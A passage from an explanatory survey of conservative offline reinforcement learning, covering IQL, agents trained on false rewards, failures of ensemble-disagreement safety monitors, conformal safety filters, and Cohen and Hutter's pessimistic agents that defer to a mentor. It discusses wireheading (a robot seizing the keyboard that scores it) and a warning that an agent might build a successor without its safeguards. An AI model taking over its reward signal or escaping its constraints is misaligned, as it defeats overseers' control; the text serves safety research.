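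At the junction, $V$ is 5.25 for $\tau = 0.5$, 5.55 for $\tau = 0.7$, 6.61 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 9.19 for $\tau = 0.99$. $\tau$ is typically 0.7, so a rare good action contributes little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this setting a compromise, because an expectile close to the maximum is more sensitive to noise in small samples.

The separate function $V$ also keeps IQL from overvaluing an action because of one lucky outcome. Suppose a lift usually takes three minutes to arrive but once arrived immediately. An expectile over whole outcomes would give extra weight to that lucky arrival. IQL takes the expectile only over actions and averages over the outcomes of each action.

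IQL then derives a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\lambda(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$. The robot takes the short corridor 89% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, but only 19% with $\lambda = 0.3$. Kostrikov and colleagues note that this step imposes an implicit distribution constraint, even though learning the values required none.

IQL did well in the ant mazes, which require an agent to combine parts of several poor runs. *PIQL* (2025) argues that IQL's restriction to recorded actions limits how far it can improve on the data, and proposes a support constraint instead. Researchers still use both IQL and CQL. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compares them on a document-retrieval task in medical prior authorization, in which insurers approve treatments in advance. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) explains how IQL learns values as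 background for a newer type of policy.

Familiar actions can still take an agent into unfamiliar states. During training, all these methods start from recorded states, but small deviations can add up once the policy is running. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extended CQL to also lower the values of unfamiliar states, which it detects by disagreement among learned models of the environment. This improved on methods that guard only against unseen actions, but it reintroduced a learned world model.

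### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps an agent near its data, the data may determine its behaviour more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on false rewards. They kept the recorded states and actions and replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then scored the agents by the true reward.

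The experiment covered five algorithms, 15 datasets from three simulated robots and 15 tasks for a robot arm. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, including those used to choose settings and to run a separate safety test. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. The table shows ATAC's scores, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

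| Data | Data-collecting policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Two-legged walker, partly trained policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained policy and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
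| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the first dataset, all three false rewards led to better results than the true one. The researchers had removed the recorded moments of falling from the data with false rewards, which might have helped. But with the same moments removed, the agent trained on the true reward still scored only 88.1. The agent trained on negated rewards was penalized for forward speed, but it hopped forward for an average of 998 of 1,000 possible steps, while the policy that collected the data lasted 457.

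The other algorithms were less consistent. On the walker data in the table, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to between 1 and 15 with false ones, and IQL's fell from 78.4 to between 53 and 72.

### Why the hopper keeps hopping

A recording of a hopper ends when the hopper falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about anything outside the data, and it can stay within the data only by staying upright. Suppose the false reward is $-1$ per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so hopping forever is worth $-100$. If the pessimistic estimate for leaving the data is $-200$, the agent keeps hopping even though it gets a negative reward at every step.

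Li, Misra and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given a false reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0,$$

where the cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 outside the support and 0 inside it. The constraint applies to the whole future, which is why these agents can do better than imitators. An imitator copies an action that is common in the current state, even if the recordings that contain it tend to end in a fall a second later.

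Staying inside the data leads to good behaviour only if the data have what the researchers call a *positive bias*, meaning that the policies that stay inside the data and do best by the false reward also do well by the true one. Expert data have this bias because an agent can stay inside them only by acting like the expert. Data also have it when recordings of bad behaviour stop early, as with the hopper. The half-cheetah cannot fall over, and all its recordings last 1,000 steps, so an agent can stay inside the mixed dataset while running badly. The varied hopper data also include many ways to stay upright, and the true reward made a large difference there. More varied data can therefore make an agent more dependent on a correct reward.

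The robot-arm tasks gave similar results. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with false ones, compared with 58% for imitation. But the researchers had modified these tasks so that a recording ended at success, and their analysis treats the agent as staying in the goal state forever. They note that data from the original version generally lack this bias.

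The true reward also indirectly helped the agents trained on false ones, because the researchers used it to choose how pessimistic those agents should be. For each dataset and reward, they picked the degree of pessimism that gave the best true score in trial runs, then trained ten new agents with it. The experiment therefore shows that some level of pessimism can make up for a false reward, but not that a designer could find that level without knowing the true reward. The tested algorithms date from 2020 to 2022, and none uses a learned simulator, although the proof also covers MOReL and MOPO, which do.

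### Safety and the test of a learned goal

The survival instinct allows some safety guarantees without a list of forbidden actions. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays inside them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely leave them, whatever its reward. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every unsafe step from the data and training ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on eight or nine tasks, depending on rounding, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

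The same effect preserves bad habits. If the porters always parked the hospital robot in front of a fire exit, a new penalty for parking there would change little, because the log has no examples of it parking anywhere else. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset may also survive a change of reward, and that even the correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour when the data contain a harmful bias.

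Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an offline agent has learned from its reward. Someone watching the hopper with the negated reward would probably conclude that its training had rewarded moving forward. Li, Misra and colleagues propose training further agents on false rewards and comparing the results. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\min}$ the lowest true return among the agents with zero, random and negated rewards, they estimate the data's positive bias as

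$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\min},\, 0\}}.$$

Using the scores in the table and 100 as the best score, this is about 12 for the first hopper dataset and 1.7 for the mixed half-cheetah data. A high number means even a false reward would have produced nearly the same performance, so a good score cannot show that the agent learned the intended goal. On the half-cheetah data, the agent scored more than twice as high with the true reward as with the negated one, which is much better evidence that it used the reward. Neither result shows what the agent would do in states outside the data.

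## Deciding whether a situation counts as observed

Every method described so far must test whether the data support an action in the current state. The test is easy when a planning model describes a truck by a dozen facts, because the same facts recur. A robot with a camera never receives the same image twice, so designers count a situation as observed if it is similar enough to one in the data. But two corridors can look identical except for a puddle, and switching on the lights can change every pixel in a picture of one corridor. A conservative method protects the robot only if its measure of similarity treats the puddle as an important difference and the lighting as a minor one.

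### Four measures of familiarity

The simplest measure is $n(s,a)$, the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$. The usual uncertainty score is $c/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ for some constant $c$, so the score after 100 uses is a tenth of the score after one. Counting only works if states recur, so the designer has to sort situations into groups. The groups must be coarse enough that situations repeat, but fine enough that a dry corridor and a wet one have separate counts. For images, Brandfonbrener and colleagues use frequency only for the action. They estimate how unfamiliar the state is with an ensemble and divide by the square root of the action's estimated frequency, so an action that the porters choose 4% of the time gets five times the state's score.

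A second approach measures the distance to the nearest recorded example. *SUMO* (2024) joins the state, the action and the model's predicted next state into one list of numbers and searches the dataset for its closest neighbours. Because the list includes the prediction, the score covers the whole transition. However, the distance depends on how the numbers represent the world. In camera images, for example, a new puddle changes fewer pixels than switching on a light, which changes nearly all of them, even though the puddle may matter more to the agent. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore derives its distance measure from a learned model of the dynamics.

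Density and manifold models learn the overall shape of the data instead of comparing single examples. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) fits an ellipsoid around the feature vectors of recorded situations and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. In MC-ETM, Fang and colleagues' method, a network takes a state, an action and a possible next state and outputs an *energy*, which is low for transitions like the recorded ones. To sharpen the boundary, the researchers train the network on near misses, made by slightly altering a compressed version of the real next state. The method then searches for the next state with the lowest energy and ends the simulated run if even that energy is above a threshold. Such a model can still give a low energy to a kind of error that the near misses did not include.

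Ensemble disagreement is the spread of several networks' predictions for a given state and action. How the spread is measured often matters little. For example, the largest difference between any two networks, which MOReL uses, ranks situations almost exactly as the standard deviation does. Disagreement can be high even where the prediction is good enough, and it can miss errors that all the networks share.

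### How well the scores track real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six ensemble scores with the actual errors of models of two simulated robots. They first tested the models on data from policies other than the one that produced the training data. They then trained policies inside the models without a penalty, picked those whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their simulated runs in the real environment.

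More recent tests use world models that predict image features. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined five networks that predict the movements of a running robot. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks on a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, then translated the predicted features back into the block's position to measure the error in pixels instead of the model's own units.

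The table shows the rank correlation between disagreement and error. A value of 1 means disagreement ranks the predictions in exactly the same order as error does, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

| Test | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, half-cheetah | 0.82 (other policies' data) | 0.61 (runs that exploit the model) |
| Lu and colleagues, hopper | 0.79 (other policies' data) | 0.79 (runs that exploit the model) |
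| Vakalis, running robot | 0.68 (actions from a policy for the task) | 0.03 (random actions) |
| Khan and Šiljak, block pushing | 0.56 (one step ahead) | 0.22 (15 steps ahead) |

Disagreement is clearly informative close to the training data. Except on the hopper, it becomes less informative in the conditions planners tend to create, because they try unusual actions and look many steps ahead. The details of the score can matter too, since two of the six scores that Lu and colleagues tested had almost no correlation with the error on the half-cheetah.

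Results conflict on how well distance predicts model error. *SUMO* reports that its distance measure correlates better with model error than ensemble methods do on 12 of 15 datasets. Vakalis found distance much worse than disagreement, with correlations of 0.52 against 0.78 for one family of models and 0.14 against 0.42 for another. The results probably differ because SUMO measures distance between robot states, while Vakalis measured it between learned features, which can be far apart even when the physical situations are similar. Vakalis also averaged the two scores, and the average was slightly better than disagreement alone on the models used to develop it and slightly worse on the other two families.

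A threshold on ensemble disagreement is not a strict test of whether a situation is in the data. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the ensemble's standard deviation ranked a large model error above a smaller one about 90% of the time, but ranked a transition far from the data above a nearer one only 79% of the time. Some distant predictions get low disagreement scores because the model generalises correctly, which helps performance.

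The score can also be noisy, because some methods calculate it by sampling possible next states and comparing their values. In *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) give an example in which 10,000 samples produced a less precise estimate than a direct calculation that takes as much computation as two samples. They argue that such noise slows training and forces designers to use larger penalties.

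### When every network agrees and is wrong

The networks in an ensemble usually share their training data and architecture, so they can make the same mistakes. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a systematic case of this in the type of world model behind Dreamer, a widely used learning system that compresses images and predicts within the compressed representation. On four simulated control tasks, they started 50-step imagined runs from unfamiliar states. Disagreement among five predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing.

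The imagined runs had drifted into regions that were common in the training data. The networks' predictions agreed about what usually happens there, but the real robot was somewhere else. The models also predicted too much reward, probably because the familiar regions mostly came from successful behaviour. A penalty on disagreement would do little to correct these overestimates. Khan and Šiljak did not find this drift in their model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. Disagreement still became less useful for identifying which predictions were wrong.

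### Failures that a good score cannot repair

The record may omit a variable that matters. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which overrides actions it predicts will cause harm, had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used only a colour camera failed in 85% of trials. A filter that also used an infrared camera succeeded in all 20.

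Kim and colleagues estimate that the colour images contained 22% of the information needed to tell safe moments from unsafe ones, compared with 80% for infrared. A simple classifier on the colour images was still right 87% of the time because most moments were safe, but its accuracy was 63% when safe and unsafe moments were weighted equally. More colour video would make hot pans look more familiar without revealing their temperature. Even when a sensor records the right variable, the model may discard it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder can become good at predicting its own next output while discarding every unstable part of the system's motion.

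The world may also change after the data were collected. Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, so the block kept sliding after a push. The physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. They had set an alarm on disagreement to go off in 5% of normal runs, and it went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no physical effect, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change in friction did.

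The explanation is that the networks had learned to predict without tracking how the block was moving. They could do this well because friction was the same throughout the training data and the block moved only while the pusher touched it. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the earlier video frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. Even on the slippery floor, the error changed by less than 3%. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, because its members would have nothing to disagree about, but they did not test one. Their evidence comes from a single task and three lightly trained networks, although the result about motion also holds for the fully trained original model.

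*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports the same weakness in a Dreamer model. A simulated car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement stayed low, and a safety filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle.

Delayed effects are harder to study. In the wax experiment, melting continues for a while after the robot lifts the pan, so the filter has to act early. Kim and colleagues also had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera cannot show whether there is anything in the bottle until some of it spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model with only camera images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the actions that then caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once.

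Those spills at least appeared in the training data. A score computed from a log can't reveal harm that the log doesn't record. Suppose the hospital robot leaves a vaccine outside the refrigerator and it spoils overnight, but the log shows only a completed delivery. More deliveries like this make the action more familiar, and the predictions still match everything the robot measures.

### What a safe trial proves

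Suppose the log records every relevant variable, nothing has changed, and the current situation exactly matches a recorded one. A single safe trial is then enough to show that an action is safe if actions have fixed results, as SAM learning assumes, but it is only weak evidence if results are random.

Let $p$ be the probability that an action causes an accident. The chance of $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest accident rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

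$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After one safe trial, the accident rate could be as high as 95%. After 10 it could be 26%, and after 100 about 3%. To show that a lift ride goes wrong at most once in 10,000 times, the hospital needs about 30,000 rides without an accident, which takes 20 months at 50 rides a day. If one ride goes wrong, it needs about 47,000 in total. Even at an accident rate of 1 in 10,000, a robot that rides 50 times a day has an 84% chance of at least one accident within a year.

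General-purpose uncertainty scores do not remove this requirement. The members of an ensemble trained on 1,000 safe rides may all predict that the next ride will be safe, although the data are compatible with an accident rate of 1 in 330. Bounds that shrink with $1/\sqrt{n}$, like the standard count-based score, require even more data at such low rates. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, would require about 150 million safe rides to establish the limit of 1 in 10,000. All these figures assume that the trials resemble future use, so 30,000 rides with an empty lower shelf do not limit the accident rate with a full one.

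### What designers can do

Better features can help when the missing information is available at some stage. Kim and colleagues used the additional sensors only during training, and the resulting filter, which had just a colour camera, was safer but also more cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on the finished world model's features, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder on the labels. A classifier trained on finished features cannot recover information that the world model's encoder has discarded.

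To handle changes in physics, Khan and Šiljak suggest models that infer friction or load from recent movement. A legged robot already adapts this way, using about half a second of its own history. No one has yet tested whether this would make disagreement respond to a slippery floor.

Another reply is to monitor for change by comparing each prediction with what happens. On the slippery floor, this observed error doubled while disagreement fell. Cao and Bansal built a safety filter that uses this error. At each step, the filter draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on recent errors, and judges the proposed action by the least safe state in the ball. When the car entered the fast zone, the radius grew and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. However, the error appears only after the robot has acted in the changed conditions, which may be too late if it slips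 at the top of a staircase.

Designers also have to choose the score above which a situation counts as unfamiliar. *UNIQ* (2026) reports that the scale of disagreement varies from task to task, so one fixed cut-off will not work for all of them. Ni and colleagues show that disagreement also varies widely within a dataset. A cut-off at the 90th percentile of the recorded scores would label a tenth of the agent's own data as unfamiliar.

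*Conformal prediction* gives thresholds a statistical guarantee. The designer collects prediction errors from separate calibration runs and sets the threshold near their 95th percentile. A new error then has about a 95% chance of staying below the threshold, provided that the new situation comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Pixels to Proofs* sets one such threshold for prediction errors and another for the ellipsoid of familiar situations. The same-distribution assumption fails for both thresholds if the floor is more slippery than it was during calibration.

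The adaptive version that Cao and Bansal use adjusts the threshold during operation. If $\alpha$ is the target rate of misses, meaning errors above the threshold, the filter updates its working rate by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the working rate and so raises the next threshold. Whatever happens in the world, the average miss rate over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \lambda)/(T\lambda)$. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 5%, the miss rate is at most 25% over 100 steps and 7% over 1,000. This is only an average, so the misses may still come at the most dangerous moments. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large ball includes states that could never occur and makes the filter too cautious. With the cap, their guarantee again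 requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs.

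## Agents that avoid events that have never happened

Most conservative methods need a measure of similarity to decide whether a situation counts as observed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not. It keeps a very large collection of world models, each with a probability, and avoids an action if any reasonably probable model predicts a bad result. A model's predictions can depend on the whole history, so no state has to recur. The agent is an idealisation that needs far more computing power than anyone has. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under certain assumptions, it will probably never be the first to cause a given *unprecedented event*, meaning one that has not yet happened in its history. This holds even if its designers never thought of the event.

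### Planning for the worst of the likely models

The agent starts by giving every world model $\nu$ a prior probability $w(\nu)$. After each step it applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to what just happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It ranks the models and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. If $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is this set, the agent follows the policy

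$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher $\beta$ brings in less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose the hospital's staff score the robot's work by typing a number into a computer, and two models fit the robot's experience. In the first, which has a probability of 69%, the reward is whatever number someone types. In the second, which has a probability of 30%, the reward is how satisfied the staff are. Delivering parcels earns 0.6 in both models. Seizing the keyboard earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. An agent that maximises expected reward seizes the keyboard, because the expected reward is about 0.69, compared with 0.6 for delivering parcels. The pessimistic agent does the same at $\beta = 0.5$, because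 its set contains only the first model, which has more than half of the probability. At $\beta = 0.95$ the set contains both models, so the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard is 0 and the robot keeps delivering parcels.

Cohen and Hutter make an informal argument of this kind about *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen (2020) expects that preventing wireheading requires a much lower $\beta$ than the formal guarantee does.

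### When the agent defers

A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can act in its place. The agent also assigns probabilities to models of the mentor's policy, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value $X_t$ of following that mentor in that world. If $Y_t$ is the worst-case value of its own best policy, it defers when

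$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad \text{or} \quad Y_t = 0,$$

where $Z_t$ is a random positive number, for instance between 0 and 2. If the mentor seems to be worth 0.8 and the agent's own policy 0.5, the agent defers with a probability of 15%. The condition $Y_t = 0$ means that, whatever the agent does, some model in the set predicts no reward at all. The real rewards must always stay above some small positive amount, so that this happens only finitely often.

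With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ in the real world $\mu$:

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \big[ V_\mu^{\pi^\beta} - V_\mu^{\pi^m} \big] \ge 0.$$

The probability of deferring also tends to zero. These results hold because, over time, each model either comes to agree with reality about the effects of what the agent actually does or loses all its probability. If the mentor's way of acting still looks better, the agent keeps deferring now and then, so the surviving models become accurate about the effects of the mentor's actions, and the agent ends up choosing those actions itself.

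Neither result specifies how long this takes. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so a robot at the bottom of a staircase satisfies it if the mentor could do no better from there. The total number of queries need not be finite, even though the probability of querying tends to zero. If that probability is $1/t$ at step $t$, for example, the expected number of queries grows without limit.

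### The rival model

The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that happens at the moment of an action, such as calling the lift during a fire alarm. It states that

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model, and $c_E$ is a constant that is smaller for more complicated events. The mentor may still cause $E$.

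The proof compares the true model $\mu$ with a second model, $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio of their prior probabilities, $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. As long as nobody has called the lift during an alarm, both models give the same probability to everything the robot observes, so the ratio stays at $c_E$.

Suppose an alarm is ringing and the rival is in the set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. Any policy that now calls the lift has a worst-case value of zero. If another action has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If no action does, then $Y_t = 0$ and the agent hands control to the mentor. In both cases the agent does not call the lift.

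The rival also has to stay in the set. The agent assigns the models outside the set a total probability of less than $1-\beta$, so the rival must be inside whenever its own probability is above $1-\beta$. This happens whenever the true model's current probability is above $(1-\beta)/c_E$. Misleading evidence can lower the true model's probability for a while, but by Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that it ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$. Setting $k = c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ gives the bound.

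The rival model works like the HALT state in MOReL, a dead end that makes unknown actions unattractive. MOReL needs a specially built detector to decide which actions lead to HALT. This agent doesn't, because for every event that is simple enough to compute, its collection of models already includes one in which that event leads to a dead end.

A corollary applies the theorem to the event "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take". If a program can recognise such actions efficiently enough, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1.

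### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Take $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$. For 99% assurance, the fraction in the bound can be at most 0.01, so

$$1 - \beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7}.$$

The agent has to consider enough models to cover 99.99999% of its belief. The rival can then drop out only if the true model's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of that is at most 1%.

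The same $\beta$ protects against every event with a $c_E$ of at least 0.001, because the same condition keeps all of their rivals in the set. The designers therefore don't have to list the disasters they want the agent to avoid, though they do have to set a limit on how complicated those disasters can be.

That limit is hard to raise. Suppose the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its program. An event that takes 10 extra bits to describe then has a $c_E$ of about 0.001. For an event that takes 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of plain text, $1-\beta$ can be at most about $8 \times 10^{-35}$. The extra code for an event may be short if the true model already calculates whatever the event depends on, but nobody knows how short it would be for "everyone is probably about to be dead", an example from Cohen's post.

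The other factor is easier to improve. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, and the agent could then use the resulting probabilities as its new prior. If this raised $w(\mu)$ from 0.01 to 0.5, the limit on $1-\beta$ would rise to $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

A more pessimistic agent also needs more observations before it starts acting. In the forum post, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that makes it safe. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter, made the same criticism in a comment. Shah doubted that any method which ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

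The theorem applies equally to harmless and harmful events. "The agent acts at step 1,000,000" is a simple event, and every action causes it. If the event's rival is in the set at that step, all actions have a worst-case value of zero, and the mentor has to take over even though the event is harmless.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the agent's collection of models includes an accurate model of the real world and a rival model for every event the proof is meant to cover. Cohen and Hutter can guarantee this by including every world model that a program could simulate within chosen limits on time and memory. An ensemble of five neural networks has no such guarantee. If all five predict that the lift will work during an alarm, the robot has no rival model to make it hesitate.

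The computation needed to recognise the event must also fit within those limits, since the rival has to check for the event at every step. This requirement matters most for delayed harm, like the vaccine that spoils overnight outside the refrigerator. The theorem covers only events that happen at the moment of an action. Cohen notes that "taking an action that will eventually cause $E$ with at least a certain probability" is itself such an event, so the theorem can apply to it. But recognising that event requires predicting the future, which may take far more computation than recognising a spoiled vaccine.

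Protection ends once the event has happened. If a porter calls the lift during a false alarm and the robot then receives any reward, the rival's prediction of zero reward was wrong and its probability drops to zero. The robot may then call the lift in later alarms, including real ones. "Calling the lift while there is smoke in the shaft" would still be unprecedented and would have its own rival, but that event is more complicated, so protecting against it requires a higher $\beta$.

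The mentor must never cause the disaster but does not have to recognise it in advance. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over methods in which a supervisor watches the agent and steps in. People may avoid a complicated series of actions simply because they would never think of it, and they may not notice when a machine is halfway through it.

Finally, the agent requires an infeasible amount of computing power. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for an approximate version of the agent evaluates every possible future up to the point where discounting makes later rewards negligible. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 1%, it looks 459 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about $10^{414}$ such futures.

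### The coin-flipping mentor

A small example shows that the agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, a possibility Cohen and Hutter had wondered about. In the example, the only actions are heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 3/4 on average. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1, so somebody who watches for long enough can tell the two apart with a statistical test.

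The agent does better than its mentor here without doing anything the mentor would never do. Always choosing heads would be best, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the proof guarantees only that heads will make up at least 50.07% of the actions.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally for larger gains. They claim that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ could use such patterns. But the worked example above needed a $\beta$ of 99.99999%, and people probably miss far fewer patterns that certain.

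The example also shows that the mentor can cause an event the agent avoids causing. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure the coin is slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor chose every action, $E$ would happen only with some small probability. With the agent in charge and a small enough bias, $E$ happens with probability 1. Yet by the precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not be the first to cause $E$. Both can be true only if the mentor makes the decisive flip. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to 99% sure, then the agent defers to the mentor, whose flip lands on heads.

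A biased-looking coin is harmless, but the same thing could happen with harmful events. The mentor must therefore avoid disaster both when working alone and from every position in which the agent might hand over control.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee with a simpler agent, which maximises ordinary expected value instead of a worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to $-1$ or below.

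If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)q$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor. Just after an unprecedented event, the agent cannot rule out such losses, for the same reason it could not rule out the rival model.

Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

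$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one has no failure probability and does not depend on $w(\mu)$.

It also offers some protection after the first occurrence. The agent can cause the $n$-th occurrence of $E$ only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If the right side is 1,000, mentors have to cause the event 36 times before the agent may cause it. A single false alarm would then no longer be enough to make the robot treat calling the lift as normal.

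Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the $L$ required, which makes the agent more hesitant. The expected number of times it hands over for safety over its lifetime is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w(\mu) = 0.01$, this bound is about 470,000 if $K(E) + C$ is 10 and about 490 billion if it is 30.

The new agent also has a learning rate, which the 2020 agent lacks. In all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, it performs close to the best of its mentors or better. To achieve this, it hands control to its mentors at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, each time for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The share of steps the mentors control shrinks to zero, but very slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, they are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion.

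Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable and that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. If no mentor is capable of an achievement and a simple program can recognise it, the agent will not reach it. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

### Attempts at practical versions

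*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a much simpler pessimistic agent that Jamie Bernardi and four colleagues built at the camp, a programme for people new to the field, with Cohen as their adviser. The agent has no world model. It keeps a distribution over each action's Q-value and judges the action by a low quantile instead of the average. The team tested it on a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over the edge meant zero reward forever. It stopped asking for help, did better than a mentor who made safe moves at random, and never fell. But the same squares keep recurring on a small grid, so the test is weak evidence about situations that never repeat, which the original design was meant to handle.

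Cohen's 2023 thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, covers the agent and a pessimistic imitator of people. Both need good estimates of uncertainty, so the thesis also develops a faster way to compute them with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, while the basic method's running time grows with the cube of that amount. Other work, such as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), avoids this computational problem by giving up Bayesian inference.

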